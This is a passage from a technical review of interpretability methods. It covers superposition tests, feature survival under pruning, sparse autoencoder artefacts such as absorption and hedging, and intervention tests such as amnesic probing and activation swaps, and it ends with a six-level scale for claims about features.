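The comparison with random texts is the most useful because those directions are also averages of differences between real activations, but the paired texts have no concept in common. The results for matched prompts also held in five other language models and when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed the layers, the threshold and the way they measured the effect. When they gradually rotated the directions from matched prompts towards random ones, p fell steadily to about 2.

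The effect is small. At the median p of 2.30 for matched prompts, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to go only about 5 per cent further than either direction alone, measured by the sine of the angle. The effect may be small partly because the directions are imprecise. In a toy network with known features and 4 to 16 times as many features as neurons, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions, but between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones.

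A value above 2 would be expected if a network computes in superposition, but it does not show that the network has more features than dimensions, because a network could also favour particular directions that are all at right angles. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim add that the weak response to small changes could reflect general robustness, or a tendency to push unusual activations back towards typical ones. In preliminary experiments, searching for directions with a high p also found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

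The experiments also provide little evidence about rare features. They tested gender, verb tense and major languages, which are common in training text, and the 33 sparse autoencoder directions that were most active in a sample of 10,000 short texts. Repeating the test with matched prompts about obscure subjects would show whether models also treat the directions of rare features differently from mixtures.

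## Pruning and sparse autoencoders as sparsity imposed after training

Pruning and sparse autoencoders both impose sparsity after training. Pruning may destroy features that training had kept. A sparse autoencoder leaves the network unchanged, but its description of the activations may miss features that are still there.

### Which features survive pruning

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, pruned three language models, Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They set between 20 and 60 per cent of the weights to zero and did not retrain the models afterwards. They used two methods. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights in the whole network. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of the activation it acts on, then removes the weights with the lowest scores in each row of a weight matrix, so a small weight can survive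 if its input is large.

To see which features survived, they trained one sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of the original model and another on the same layer of the pruned model. Each autoencoder learned a dictionary with eight times as many entries as the layer had dimensions. An entry is a direction together with a rule for when it is active, and at most 64 entries could be active on any token. An entry in the original model's dictionary counted as surviving if its direction and one in the pruned model's dictionary were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

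The table shows survival rates for all entries, for the fifth active least often, and for the fifth active most often. It also gives each model's perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 64 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 64 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Pruning | All entries | Rarest fifth | Most frequent fifth | Perplexity before and after |
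|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Magnitude, 30% | 52% | 76% | 15% | 64 → 333 |
| Gemma 3 | Wanda, 30% | 67% | 85% | 35% | 64 → 822 |
| Gemma 3 | Wanda, 50% | 31% | 65% | 0.6% | 64 → 34,020 |
| Gemma 2 | Magnitude, 30% | 21% | 27% | 13% | 410 → 2,359 |
| Gemma 2 | Wanda, 30% | 79% | 87% | 55% | 410 → 489 |
| Llama 3.2 | Magnitude, 50% | 51% | 77% | 1.5% | 18 → 2,583 |
| Llama 3.2 | Wanda, 50% | 71% | 91% | 23% | 18 → 53 |

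In 11 of the 17 comparisons, the survival rate fell at every step from the rarest fifth of features to the most frequent. Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features carry general information through weights that many features share, so removing weights is more likely to disturb them.

The matching method could also produce this pattern. In the paper, fewer than 4 per cent of entries matched between two dictionaries trained on the same model from different random starts. The paper argues that the much higher survival rates must therefore reflect the network. But its comparisons between original and pruned models use the same random seed as a reference. If both dictionaries began with the same random directions, an entry that hardly moved during training would match its counterpart regardless of what pruning did. Rare entries may well have moved the least, because they were active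 on fewer training examples. To test this, researchers could train two dictionaries from the same start on unrelated networks and count the matching entries.

Another of their tests avoids the problem by applying one published dictionary, trained on the original Gemma 3, to the pruned versions. It left 1.1 per cent of the variance unexplained in the original model and 2.4 per cent after Wanda had removed half the weights. At that level of pruning, almost none of the frequent entries had a match in the new dictionary, yet the old one still described the activations well, with about as many active entries as before. Some frequent features may therefore have survived, and the new dictionary may have divided them up differently.

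### Rare features and atypical examples

Studies of accuracy seem to suggest the opposite. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) found that compressing a network barely changed its overall accuracy but caused disproportionately many errors on a small subset of examples. Pruning most hurt performance on underrepresented features. In Hooker's 2019 experiments, the images most affected by pruning were often atypical or noisy, and people also found them harder to classify.

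These results don't necessarily conflict, because a network can make more errors on atypical examples without losing any feature. Suppose the correct class leads the next by 5 points for a typical image and by 0.5 points for an atypical one, and pruning adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 to each lead. The network would misclassify the typical image less than once in a million times and the atypical one about 31 per cent of the time.

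An example can also be atypical without containing a rare feature. A photograph of a cow on a beach, for instance, combines two common features in an unusual way.

In the language models, the two kinds of measurement can give very different results. With half its weights removed by Wanda, Gemma 3 could barely predict text, but 65 per cent of its rarest entries still had a match. With 30 per cent removed, Wanda preserved more of the model's entries than magnitude pruning did but left it with a worse perplexity. A direct test would check whether a single rare feature's direction survives pruning and whether the pruned model still gives correct answers that depend on that feature.

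### How the sparsity penalty works

A sparse autoencoder processes a list of activations, x, in two steps. The encoder first gives each entry a strength:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the pattern that activates entry i, and bᵢ is a bias that can keep the entry at zero when the match is weak. The decoder then adds up the entries' directions, dᵢ, in proportion to their strengths, along with a constant c:

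x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this design to study Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. They trained their dictionaries to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the sizes of the entries' contributions. Each size includes the length of the entry's direction, so training can't lower the penalty by making the strengths smaller and the directions longer.

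Suppose a feature adds a vector of length a to the activations, and an entry has the same direction and length 1. Recording the feature with strength f adds (a − f)² + λf to the loss, where λf is the penalty. This sum is lowest at f = a − λ/2, or at f = 0 if a is less than λ/2. The penalty therefore makes every recorded feature look weaker than it is and leaves the weakest features unrecorded.

Templeton and colleagues rescaled the activations so that their average squared length equalled the number of dimensions, then set λ to 5. They did not publish the model's width, but if the layer had 4,096 dimensions, the activations would have a typical length of 64. A feature on its own would then have to contribute a vector longer than 2.5, about 4 per cent of that length, to appear in the dictionary.

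Once a feature has a dictionary entry, its rarity doesn't affect whether it is worth recording, as with the activation penalty in the toy models. But a dictionary has a limited number of entries, and an entry for a common feature usually removes more total error. Some designs replace the penalty with a fixed limit on active entries, like the limit of 64 in the pruning study. This avoids shrinking every entry's strength but still favours descriptions that use few entries.

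### Absorption

The penalty can also change what a dictionary entry represents. The word "short" always starts with S, so a dictionary with separate entries for "short" and "starts with S" would need both to describe it. If the two features' directions are perpendicular unit vectors, using both entries adds 2λ to the loss. A single entry pointing along their sum reproduces the same activations but adds only √2·λ, or about 1.41λ.

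Training therefore favours a "short" entry that also contains the direction for "starts with S", and a "starts with S" entry that is inactive on "short". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They demonstrated it with four artificial features at right angles and a dictionary of four entries. When the features occurred independently, each entry matched one feature. When the researchers made one feature occur only with a second, more general feature, the entry for the general feature became inactive whenever the specific one was present.

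They found the same pattern in a published dictionary for the language model Gemma-2-2B. One entry was active on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", although a linear probe could still read the first letter there. The entry for "short" pointed only slightly in the probe's direction, but it was active about five times as strongly as the "starts with S" entry usually was, so it supplied a similar amount of information about the first letter.

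Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active entries. In the clinic's network, an entry for "mentions a bird" could be inactive on letters about parrots. A researcher relying on that entry would wrongly conclude that the network had not represented the bird.

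### Splitting and hedging

A larger dictionary may split one feature among several entries. This is called feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest had one entry for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven, all more specific. Chanin and colleagues found separate entries for tokens starting with uppercase L and lowercase l. Such entries can still be useful, but their number depends on the dictionary as well as the network.

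A dictionary with too few entries can have the opposite problem, feature hedging, in which an entry for one feature picks up part of the direction of another that often occurs with it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) lists hedging as a known fault.

Suppose half of the clinic's letters about dogs ask for a vaccination, and the dictionary has an entry for dogs but none for vaccinations. The directions of the two features have length 1 and are at right angles. If the entry points only along the "dog" direction, the squared error from "vaccination" is 1 in half of these letters and 0 in the others, an average of 0.5. If the entry also includes half of the "vaccination" direction, the squared error is 0.25 in every letter. This makes the entry's direction slightly longer, which raises the sparsity penalty, but the total loss still falls if λ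 is small.

Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, whereas absorption comes from the pressure to use few entries. A larger dictionary could give "vaccination" its own entry, but absorption also tends to increase with dictionary size, so changing the size may not solve both problems.

### The unexplained remainder

Every dictionary also leaves part of the activations unexplained, which Shi and colleagues call dark matter. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 per cent of the variance, with fewer than 300 entries active on an average token. The unexplained part can include features too weak or too rare to have an entry, as well as any structure that a sum of directions cannot describe.

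A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can leave little variance unexplained and still miss many rare features. Suppose it misses 100,000 features, each present in one token in a million. If each feature adds a vector whose squared length is 1 per cent of the total variance, missing all of them would lower the variance explained by only 0.1 percentage points.

Korznikov and colleagues tested this with artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. Each input contained about 20 features. The rarest feature appeared in about three in a million inputs and the most common in six in a hundred. They gave each dictionary 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active entries per input, which matched the data.

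All four dictionary designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. The activations contained every feature by construction, so the omissions were due entirely to the dictionaries.

Crowding alone can't explain why TopK failed on the rare features. Packing many features into few dimensions made the test demanding, but TopK still recovered 99.9 per cent of the features when all were equally frequent.

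### The missing London boroughs

Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, could list all the London boroughs when asked and name dozens of streets in many of them. But Templeton and colleagues found entries in their largest dictionary for only about 60 per cent of the 32 boroughs, which left about 13 with no entry they could find.

To search for a particular concept, they gave the model a prompt naming it and took the five most active entries on the last token. Claude wrote a description of what activated each entry, and a person judged whether any description picked out the concept. The search could therefore miss an entry that ranked below fifth or had a vague description. The model's answers also don't prove that each borough has its own direction in the middle layer, where the dictionary was trained. Several more general entries could together identify a place, as "large non-capital city" and "in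 New York state" would for New York City.

A wider survey of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods gives stronger evidence that the dictionary's size matters. In each category, the larger dictionaries had entries for rarer concepts. A concept had a 50 per cent chance of having its own entry when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working entries. In the largest dictionary, about 65 per cent of entries were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left only about 12 million working entries. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion working entries to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

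All three dictionaries came from the same network, so if a concept appears only in the larger ones, the network must have represented something about it even though the smaller dictionary has no entry for it. A missing entry therefore doesn't show that the network has dropped a feature. A probe would be a better test because it looks for that one feature, while a dictionary has a limited number of entries for all of them.

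### Dictionaries with nearly random directions

An entry that is present can also mislead. Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with constrained versions. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These are the results for one common design, with about 160 active entries per token:

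| Test | Ordinary dictionary | Directions near their random start |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predicting when an entry is active from a written description | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy of predicting a concept from the best single entry | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Success at editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Directions "near their random start" could still change a good deal. A random direction in the layer's 2,304 dimensions is almost at right angles to any given feature, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. The constraint allows training to raise this to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a direction is extremely unlikely to reach a similarity of 0.8 with an arbitrary feature, but a weaker alignment might be enough for many tests.

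Stricter versions are therefore more informative. When each direction must keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to its starting direction, its highest possible alignment with a typical feature falls to about 0.3. The dictionary still explained 69 per cent of the variance and scored 0.64 for predicting concepts and 0.68 for editing. With fixed random directions, drawn to match the overall spread of the activations, it explained 57 per cent of the variance and scored 0.69 for predicting concepts and 0.55 for editing.

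Random directions can predict concepts well partly because the activations already contain the information, as with probes on untrained networks. The dictionary also had 73,728 entries, so some were likely to correlate with a given concept by chance.

Training still helped. In 30 comparisons across several layers, models and constrained versions, the ordinary dictionaries always explained significantly more variance. They were also significantly better at predicting concepts in 21 of the comparisons and at editing in 20. When the predictor could use five entries instead of one, the ordinary dictionary from the table scored 0.85, against 0.72 for the version with directions near their random start. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the tests, not as proof that dictionaries find nothing real.

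A clear description of an entry is therefore weak evidence that the entry matches a feature of the network. Even a correct match doesn't show how much the network uses the feature, if at all. In the pruning study, for example, deleting the best-preserved entries changed the models' outputs about as much as deleting the worst-preserved ones.

### Counting features under adversarial training

Despite these faults, a dictionary offers a way to estimate how many features a network represents. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, first calculate each entry's share, pᵢ, of the total activation across many inputs. They then define the number of effective features as

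F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four entries with equal shares give an F of 4. If one entry has 97 per cent of the activation and the other three have 1 per cent each, F is about 1.2. In 100 toy autoencoders, this estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with one calculated directly from the models' weights.

Bereska and colleagues used it to study adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs with small changes designed to fool it. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that overlapping features make networks easier to fool, which implies that adversarial training should reduce the number of features. In image classifiers, the effect depended on the task and the size of the network. The number of features rose to as much as twice its original level with two classes and fell by up to 60 per cent with ten. Networks with a single layer of 8 units lost effective features, while those with 512 units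 gained them.

Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity add features as a defense, while networks without it represent fewer. That would extend the toy-model results on limited width to trained classifiers. The measured number of features also fell when they trained networks with dropout, as the toy experiments would suggest.

However, the count depends on how Bereska and colleagues train the dictionary. With a very weak sparsity penalty, the count kept rising as they made the dictionary larger, because features split into more entries. With a very strong penalty, most features disappeared. The count levelled off at intermediate strengths, but they still recommend using it only to compare networks analysed in the same way.

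The comparison may be unfair even with identical settings, because the penalty hides features below a fixed strength. If adversarial training made the activations larger, the same penalty would hide fewer features unless the researchers rescaled the activations first.

The formula also gives little weight to rare features, and its result can change without any feature appearing or disappearing. In the example with four entries, F would rise from 1.2 to 4 if the entries' shares became equal, even though the same four features were present throughout. To find out which features are new, Bereska and colleagues propose training a single dictionary on the ordinary and adversarially trained networks together.

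## Intervention tests of whether decodable features are used

A probe or a dictionary can show that a layer contains information about a feature, but testing whether the network uses that information requires changing the activations.

### Removing, swapping and adding a feature

Suppose a probe detects the feature "is written in French" along a unit vector v in the activations h. The removal edit introduced earlier changes h to h − (v·h)v, and the addition edit changes it to h + αv, where α sets the size of the edit. Swapping replaces part of h with activations from another input, such as an English translation of the same text.

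If the next layer computes a weighted sum, u·h, removal changes that sum by −(v·h)(u·v) and addition changes it by α(u·v). When u is at right angles to v, neither edit has any effect, even if the probe detects French perfectly. But an effect doesn't prove that the network uses French. If the direction for "dog" overlaps with v, a layer that responds only to dogs will also respond to the edit. Researchers therefore compare the edit with controls, such as removing random directions.

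### Properties that the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, made a property useless for a task and then tested whether a probe could still decode it. They trained networks to classify whether the second of two sentences followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. To make tense useless, they kept only training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They did the same for subject number and object number, keeping only pairs with singular subjects or only pairs with singular objects. For comparison, they trained networks on the same number of ordinary pairs.

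The table gives the range of probe accuracy across four network designs. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The probe's training and test sentences used different words for each property, so it could not succeed by memorising which verb forms are past tense, for example.

| Property | Ordinary pairs | Property held constant | Held constant, random word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 80–83% | 78–83% | 61–63% |
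| Number of the subject | 77–82% | 76–80% | 67–71% |
| Number of the object | 73–76% | 72–75% | 62–64% |

Making a property useless hardly changed how well the probe could decode it. Much of the information came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word at the input. The networks started with embeddings from earlier training on other text. With random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy fell but stayed above chance, and was again about the same whether or not the property varied in training.

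Holding a property constant is a weak test of whether training discards it. If the training data contains no present tense, nothing in training teaches the network to ignore the difference between tenses. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment that used strings of the letters a and b. The task was to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and half of the strings, chosen at random, also contained a c. The network solved the task perfectly, yet a probe still detected the c about 90 per cent of the time. Even when training also penalised the network for making the c readable, new probes detected it at least 94 per cent of the time.

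Ravichander and colleagues varied the width of the hidden layer from 10 to 600 units. The narrower networks solved the task equally well but contained less decodable information about irrelevant properties. This fits the toy-model results on limited space. However, the researchers did not probe an untrained network, so it is unclear whether training added this information or left it in place.

### Removing properties from BERT

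Ravichander and colleagues chose the task, so they knew it didn't require the property. In an ordinary language model, nobody knows in advance which properties matter. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) therefore removed grammatical properties from BERT, a language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it.

They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT's last hidden layer, removed the directions it used, and trained another classifier on what remained. They repeated this until a new classifier did no more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the edited activations to the part of BERT that predicts the word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

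Before any edit, BERT's word accuracy was 94 per cent. It was this high because BERT could see the word it had to predict.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
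| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries could be decoded well with a probe, but removing them did no harm. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was about 0.09. With so few properties, the correlation would have to be close to 0.9 to be statistically significant, so the phrase-boundary result is better evidence than the correlation.

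Removing information about grammatical relations had the largest effect, lowering word accuracy by 87 points, but removing 738 random directions lowered it by 82. BERT's layers have 768 dimensions, so the random removal leaves about 4 per cent of a typical activation vector's squared length, which would make almost any information hard to recover. The effect of removing information about broad parts of speech is more convincing, because accuracy fell by 32 points, compared with 4 for random directions.

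Elazar and colleagues also checked whether they had removed more than the property. They gave the correct label back to the model and retrained its output layer. Word accuracy returned to at least 92 per cent for parts of speech and named entities, but only to 74 per cent for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had destroyed other information too.

### Where a network uses a count

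The effect of an edit can also depend on its position, as in the counting network described earlier. The network has 12 layers. Along with the image patches, it processes a summary token whose activations determine the final answer. Huang and Chang compared an image of two objects, A and B, with a copy from which they had removed B.

Object A is the same in both images, so if its activations contained information only about A, swapping them between the images would change nothing. But the middle-layer swap described earlier did change the answer, so A's activations must have contained information about the rest of the image that the probe mostly missed.

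The summary token showed the opposite mismatch. A probe could read the count from it with about 90 per cent accuracy by the middle layers, but swapping the token changed the answer only in the last layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the middle layers are still copying information from the patches into the summary token, which would weaken the effect of the swap. This copying seems to have stopped by the last layers, so the count in the patches, though still readable, can no longer affect the answer.

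A swap replaces everything in a patch's activations, so it can't identify which feature caused a change in the answer. Taking the rectangle's activations from an image with a rectangle and two squares and swapping them into an image with only the rectangle raised the answer from one to two, but never to three. The middle-layer patches may therefore contain a signal for "more objects" rather than the count itself.

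### Probe directions that do and do not change behaviour

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, tested a more specific edit. They studied a network that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. A linear probe with weights w could estimate how much of the task remained, and it explained 95 per cent of the variance. To change its estimate by 0.2, they added

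(0.2/‖w‖²) w

to the activations. Probes on the later layers found no change in progress, and the robot's actions did not become those it would take at the later stage of the task.

This doesn't show that the network ignores progress, because the direction used to read a feature can differ from the direction used to write it. Suppose progress moves the activations along (1, 0) and an unrelated signal moves them along (1, 1). A probe with weights (1, −1) reads progress without picking up the other signal. Adding (0.1, −0.1) to the activations raises the probe's estimate by 0.2, but it also subtracts 0.1 of the unrelated signal while adding 0.2 of progress, which produces an unusual combination of features.

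The probe may also have been measuring something narrower than progress. When Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the instruction to name a different object, the probe's estimate hardly changed, so it probably relied on the image alone. They trained a second probe that responded to the instruction, but it explained only 33 per cent of the variance.

Tiwari and colleagues started from a direction that does affect behaviour. They told a version of Gemma-2-9B to give false answers about whether statements were true, and used a probe that separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing the probe's direction from one layer changed 18.1 per cent of the answers. They then removed sets of 16 entries from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary to see which ones accounted for the effect:

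| What they removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 entries that were close to the direction and to which the answer was sensitive | 12.1% |
| The 16 entries closest to the direction | 6.8% |
| 16 random entries | 0.7% |

The size of the edit doesn't explain these differences. Removing the 16 closest entries took away 13.9 per cent of the activations' length, compared with 5.7 per cent for the set in the second row. It also moved the probe's output more than three times as far, but changed only about half as many answers.

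Closeness to the probe is a poor guide partly because it doesn't reflect how active an entry is. If entry i has direction dᵢ and strength fᵢ, removing it changes the probe's output by −fᵢ(w·dᵢ), so removing an inactive entry has no effect even if it is perfectly aligned with the probe. Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 entries using both alignment and activity, and removing them changed 17.6 per cent of the answers.

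The set in the second row had an advantage because its selection took the model's answers into account. The difference was smaller on statements not used in the selection, where a set chosen in the same way changed 12.2 per cent of answers and an equal number of other entries close to the probe changed 8.5 per cent.

It is also unclear whether these entries represent truth. In a test on 800 statements, removing the entries changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. Part of their effect may be to make the model more likely to answer "True", whatever the statement.

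### Dictionary entries that are never active

Bal tested individual dictionary entries in the toy autoencoder that kept 22 of its 32 features, where the correct directions were known. Bal trained dictionaries on the autoencoder's hidden layer and counted a feature as recovered if an entry had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it.

The better dictionary recovered all 22 features, but for two of them the matching entry was never active when the feature was present, so removing that entry had no effect. Both matches had a similarity above 0.999.

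Pairs of opposite features explain this result. For example, features 1 and 8 pointed in opposite directions along one axis, and both matched the same entry. An entry's strength cannot normally be negative, so this one was active for feature 1 but never for feature 8. It therefore could not be used to detect feature 8. Bal could still add feature 8 by forcing the entry to a negative value, which raised the output for feature 8 about 310 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average.

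The toy network reproduces feature 8 in its output, so the inactive entry is an error in the dictionary and doesn't show that the network ignores the feature. Absorption, described in the previous section, can mislead researchers in the same way.

Estimates of how often this happens are still rough. Bal's abstract gives a figure of up to 77 per cent for features that pass the 0.90 threshold in a poor dictionary, but that figure is 17 of all 22 best matches, and only one of the 17 passed the threshold. In a later run with stricter controls on randomness, 3 of 18 recovered features had inactive entries in the poor dictionary, as did 2 of 22 in the good one. Bal also tested 83 concepts on a published dictionary for GPT-2, with a lower threshold of 0.5. Seven passed, and one of those had an inactive entry.

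### Counting encoded and used features

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) applies the same distinction on a larger scale. The researchers studied three models that process EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity at the scalp. They tested 63 features that specialists already use, such as signal strength in a frequency band, on five tasks that included recognising sleep stages and detecting seizures. This gave 945 combinations of model, task and feature.

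For each case, they found the layer where a linear probe could read the feature best. They counted the feature as encoded if the probe did clearly better than probes for shuffled or random values. They then removed the directions in which the activations varied with the feature, and counted the feature as used if performance reliably fell, and fell more than when they removed random directions.

| Result | Cases | Share |
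|---|---|---|
| Encoded and used | 648 | 68.6% |
| Encoded, with no reliable evidence of use | 199 | 21.1% |
| Not encoded | 98 | 10.4% |

By this criterion, the models therefore used about three-quarters of the encoded features, though the proportion varied greatly. One model, CSBrain, used 47 of the 63 features to recognise sleep stages but only 6 to detect stress.

Both counts have a likely source of error. Several of the frequency features have correlations above 0.8 with one another, so removing one also removes much of the others. A feature can therefore count as used because the model relies on a similar one. A small test set can also hide a real but modest fall in performance, in which case the study would place the feature among the 199. The researchers found that frequency features as a group remained important after they merged the near-duplicates, but this doesn't show which individual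 features the models used.

### The feature may have another copy

Removing a signal can have no visible effect if the network has a second copy of the information. Suppose two units in the clinic's network both detect French, and either one is enough to send a letter to a French-speaking vet. Removing either unit's signal alone doesn't change where the letter goes, but removing both does.

Language models can also adjust after an edit. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite a 2024 study in which Rushing and Nanda removed attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Later components partly made up for the loss, by an amount that varied between inputs. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) examines a small language model whose units perform explicit logical operations. It reports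 that the model used the features its readable units tracked, although the individual units were redundant.

Researchers usually respond by removing several copies together. Hu and colleagues give an example from mice, which have preparatory activity in both halves of the brain before a movement. When experimenters briefly silenced the relevant region in one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced it in both halves, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. Silencing it in only one half would have made the region seem less important than it was.

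Redundancy is unlikely to explain the result on phrase boundaries. Elazar and colleagues removed directions until no linear classifier could find the property in the edited layer, which fed directly into the word prediction. No later layer could have supplied another copy, though the edited layer might still have encoded the property nonlinearly.

This objection is stronger for the counting study, because many patches contained the count in the last layers. In one image, Huang and Chang swapped two object patches at once and still found no effect in the last three layers. Swapping all the patches at once would be a better test.

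### The edit may do other damage

An edit can also have a misleading effect if it produces activations that no real input would produce, or if it damages overlapping features, as in the clinic's one-dimensional layer. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of c, removing one leaves 1 − c² of the other's signal along its own direction. At c = 0.1 the loss is 1 per cent, but it can become large when researchers remove hundreds of directions.

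Suddenly silencing one part of a network can also disrupt other parts. Hu and colleagues describe how silencing one brain region in zebra finches immediately disrupts singing, partly by disrupting other circuits, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover.

This objection mainly concerns edits that change the output. Damage to other features is unlikely to explain why removing phrase boundaries left BERT's accuracy intact. For edits that do have an effect, researchers can check several things:

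- Random directions show how much harm comes from removing that many dimensions.
- Restoring the correct label, as Elazar and colleagues did, shows whether the loss of the property can account for the harm.
- Swapping in activations from a real input avoids inventing values, although the combination of old and new activations may still be unusual.
- The output should remain sensible. In the experiments by Tiwari and colleagues, the model always continued to answer "True" or "False".

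Random dictionary entries are a weaker control than random directions because most entries are inactive on any one input, and removing an inactive entry has no effect. In the study by Tiwari and colleagues, the 16 entries closest to the probe are therefore a more useful comparison than the 16 random ones.

### The feature may matter elsewhere

A feature that has no effect on one task may affect another. The clinic's network may not need a letter's language to forward it, but a network that also writes the reply would need it. In the EEG study, all 63 features counted as used in at least one combination of model and task, and 50 were used by all three models on at least two tasks. So the 199 cases without evidence of use do not point to any feature that the models never need.

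Elazar and colleagues repeated their test with the target word hidden, as it usually is when BERT is trained. Removing information about where phrases end lowered word accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, compared with 57.3 per cent when random directions were removed. Removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by less. Phrase boundaries seem to help BERT a little when it has to infer a word from its context, although they did not help when it could see the word.

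In many language models, activations at one token can also influence predictions several tokens later, so an edit that leaves the next word unchanged could still alter the rest of the sentence. A fuller test would measure the effect on a longer passage. Later training can also bring an unused feature back into use, as with the suppressed feature in the toy model. Anyone claiming that a feature is unused therefore needs to specify the network, layer, task and inputs.

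### Six levels of claim

These studies support different kinds of claim about a feature. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels:

1. Representation: some predictor does better with the activations than without them.
2. Accessibility: a stated kind of predictor can recover the feature to a stated accuracy.
3. Identification: a method can recover the feature's actual direction from the activations.
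4. Functional substitution: replacing the activations with a reconstruction preserves the network's behaviour.
5. Causal deployment: changing the feature changes behaviour through the proposed route.
6. Mechanistic faithfulness: an explanation correctly predicts the results of new changes that played no part in building it.

The levels do not form a strict sequence, and the results in this section often reach one without reaching those below it.

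| Result | Level it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Ravichander and colleagues: useless properties | 1, and 2 if about 90% accuracy is enough | They did not edit the activations |
| Elazar and colleagues: parts of speech | 2 and 5 at the last layer | Whether earlier layers use them too |
| Elazar and colleagues: phrase boundaries in visible words | 2 | Use in earlier layers |
| Huang and Chang: object patches in the last layers | 2 | The effect of swapping all patches |
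| Huang and Chang: object patches in the middle layers | 1, and part of 5 | Which feature caused the change |
| Tiwari and colleagues: truth direction | 2 and part of 5 | Whether the effect comes from truth or from a tendency to answer "True" |
| Bal: inactive entries in the toy model | 3, and 5 only for adding the feature | How common they are in language models |
| *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?*: the 648 used cases | 2 and part of 5 | Which of several correlated features the models used |
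| Bhardwaj and colleagues: task progress | 2 | Whether another direction would change the actions |

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a simpler three-step scale of associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactual claims about what would have happened for a particular input. Their example is a language model that refuses some requests. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, refusal is decodable from that layer. If editing activations changes how often the model refuses, the edit has an effect under the tested conditions. Even then, the edited activations need not be the mechanism behind refusal, and the edit may fail on new kinds of prompt.

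No result in the table reaches level 6. The earlier test that moved activations between neurons in a toy network came closer, because its outcome matched a prediction from the researchers' explanation.
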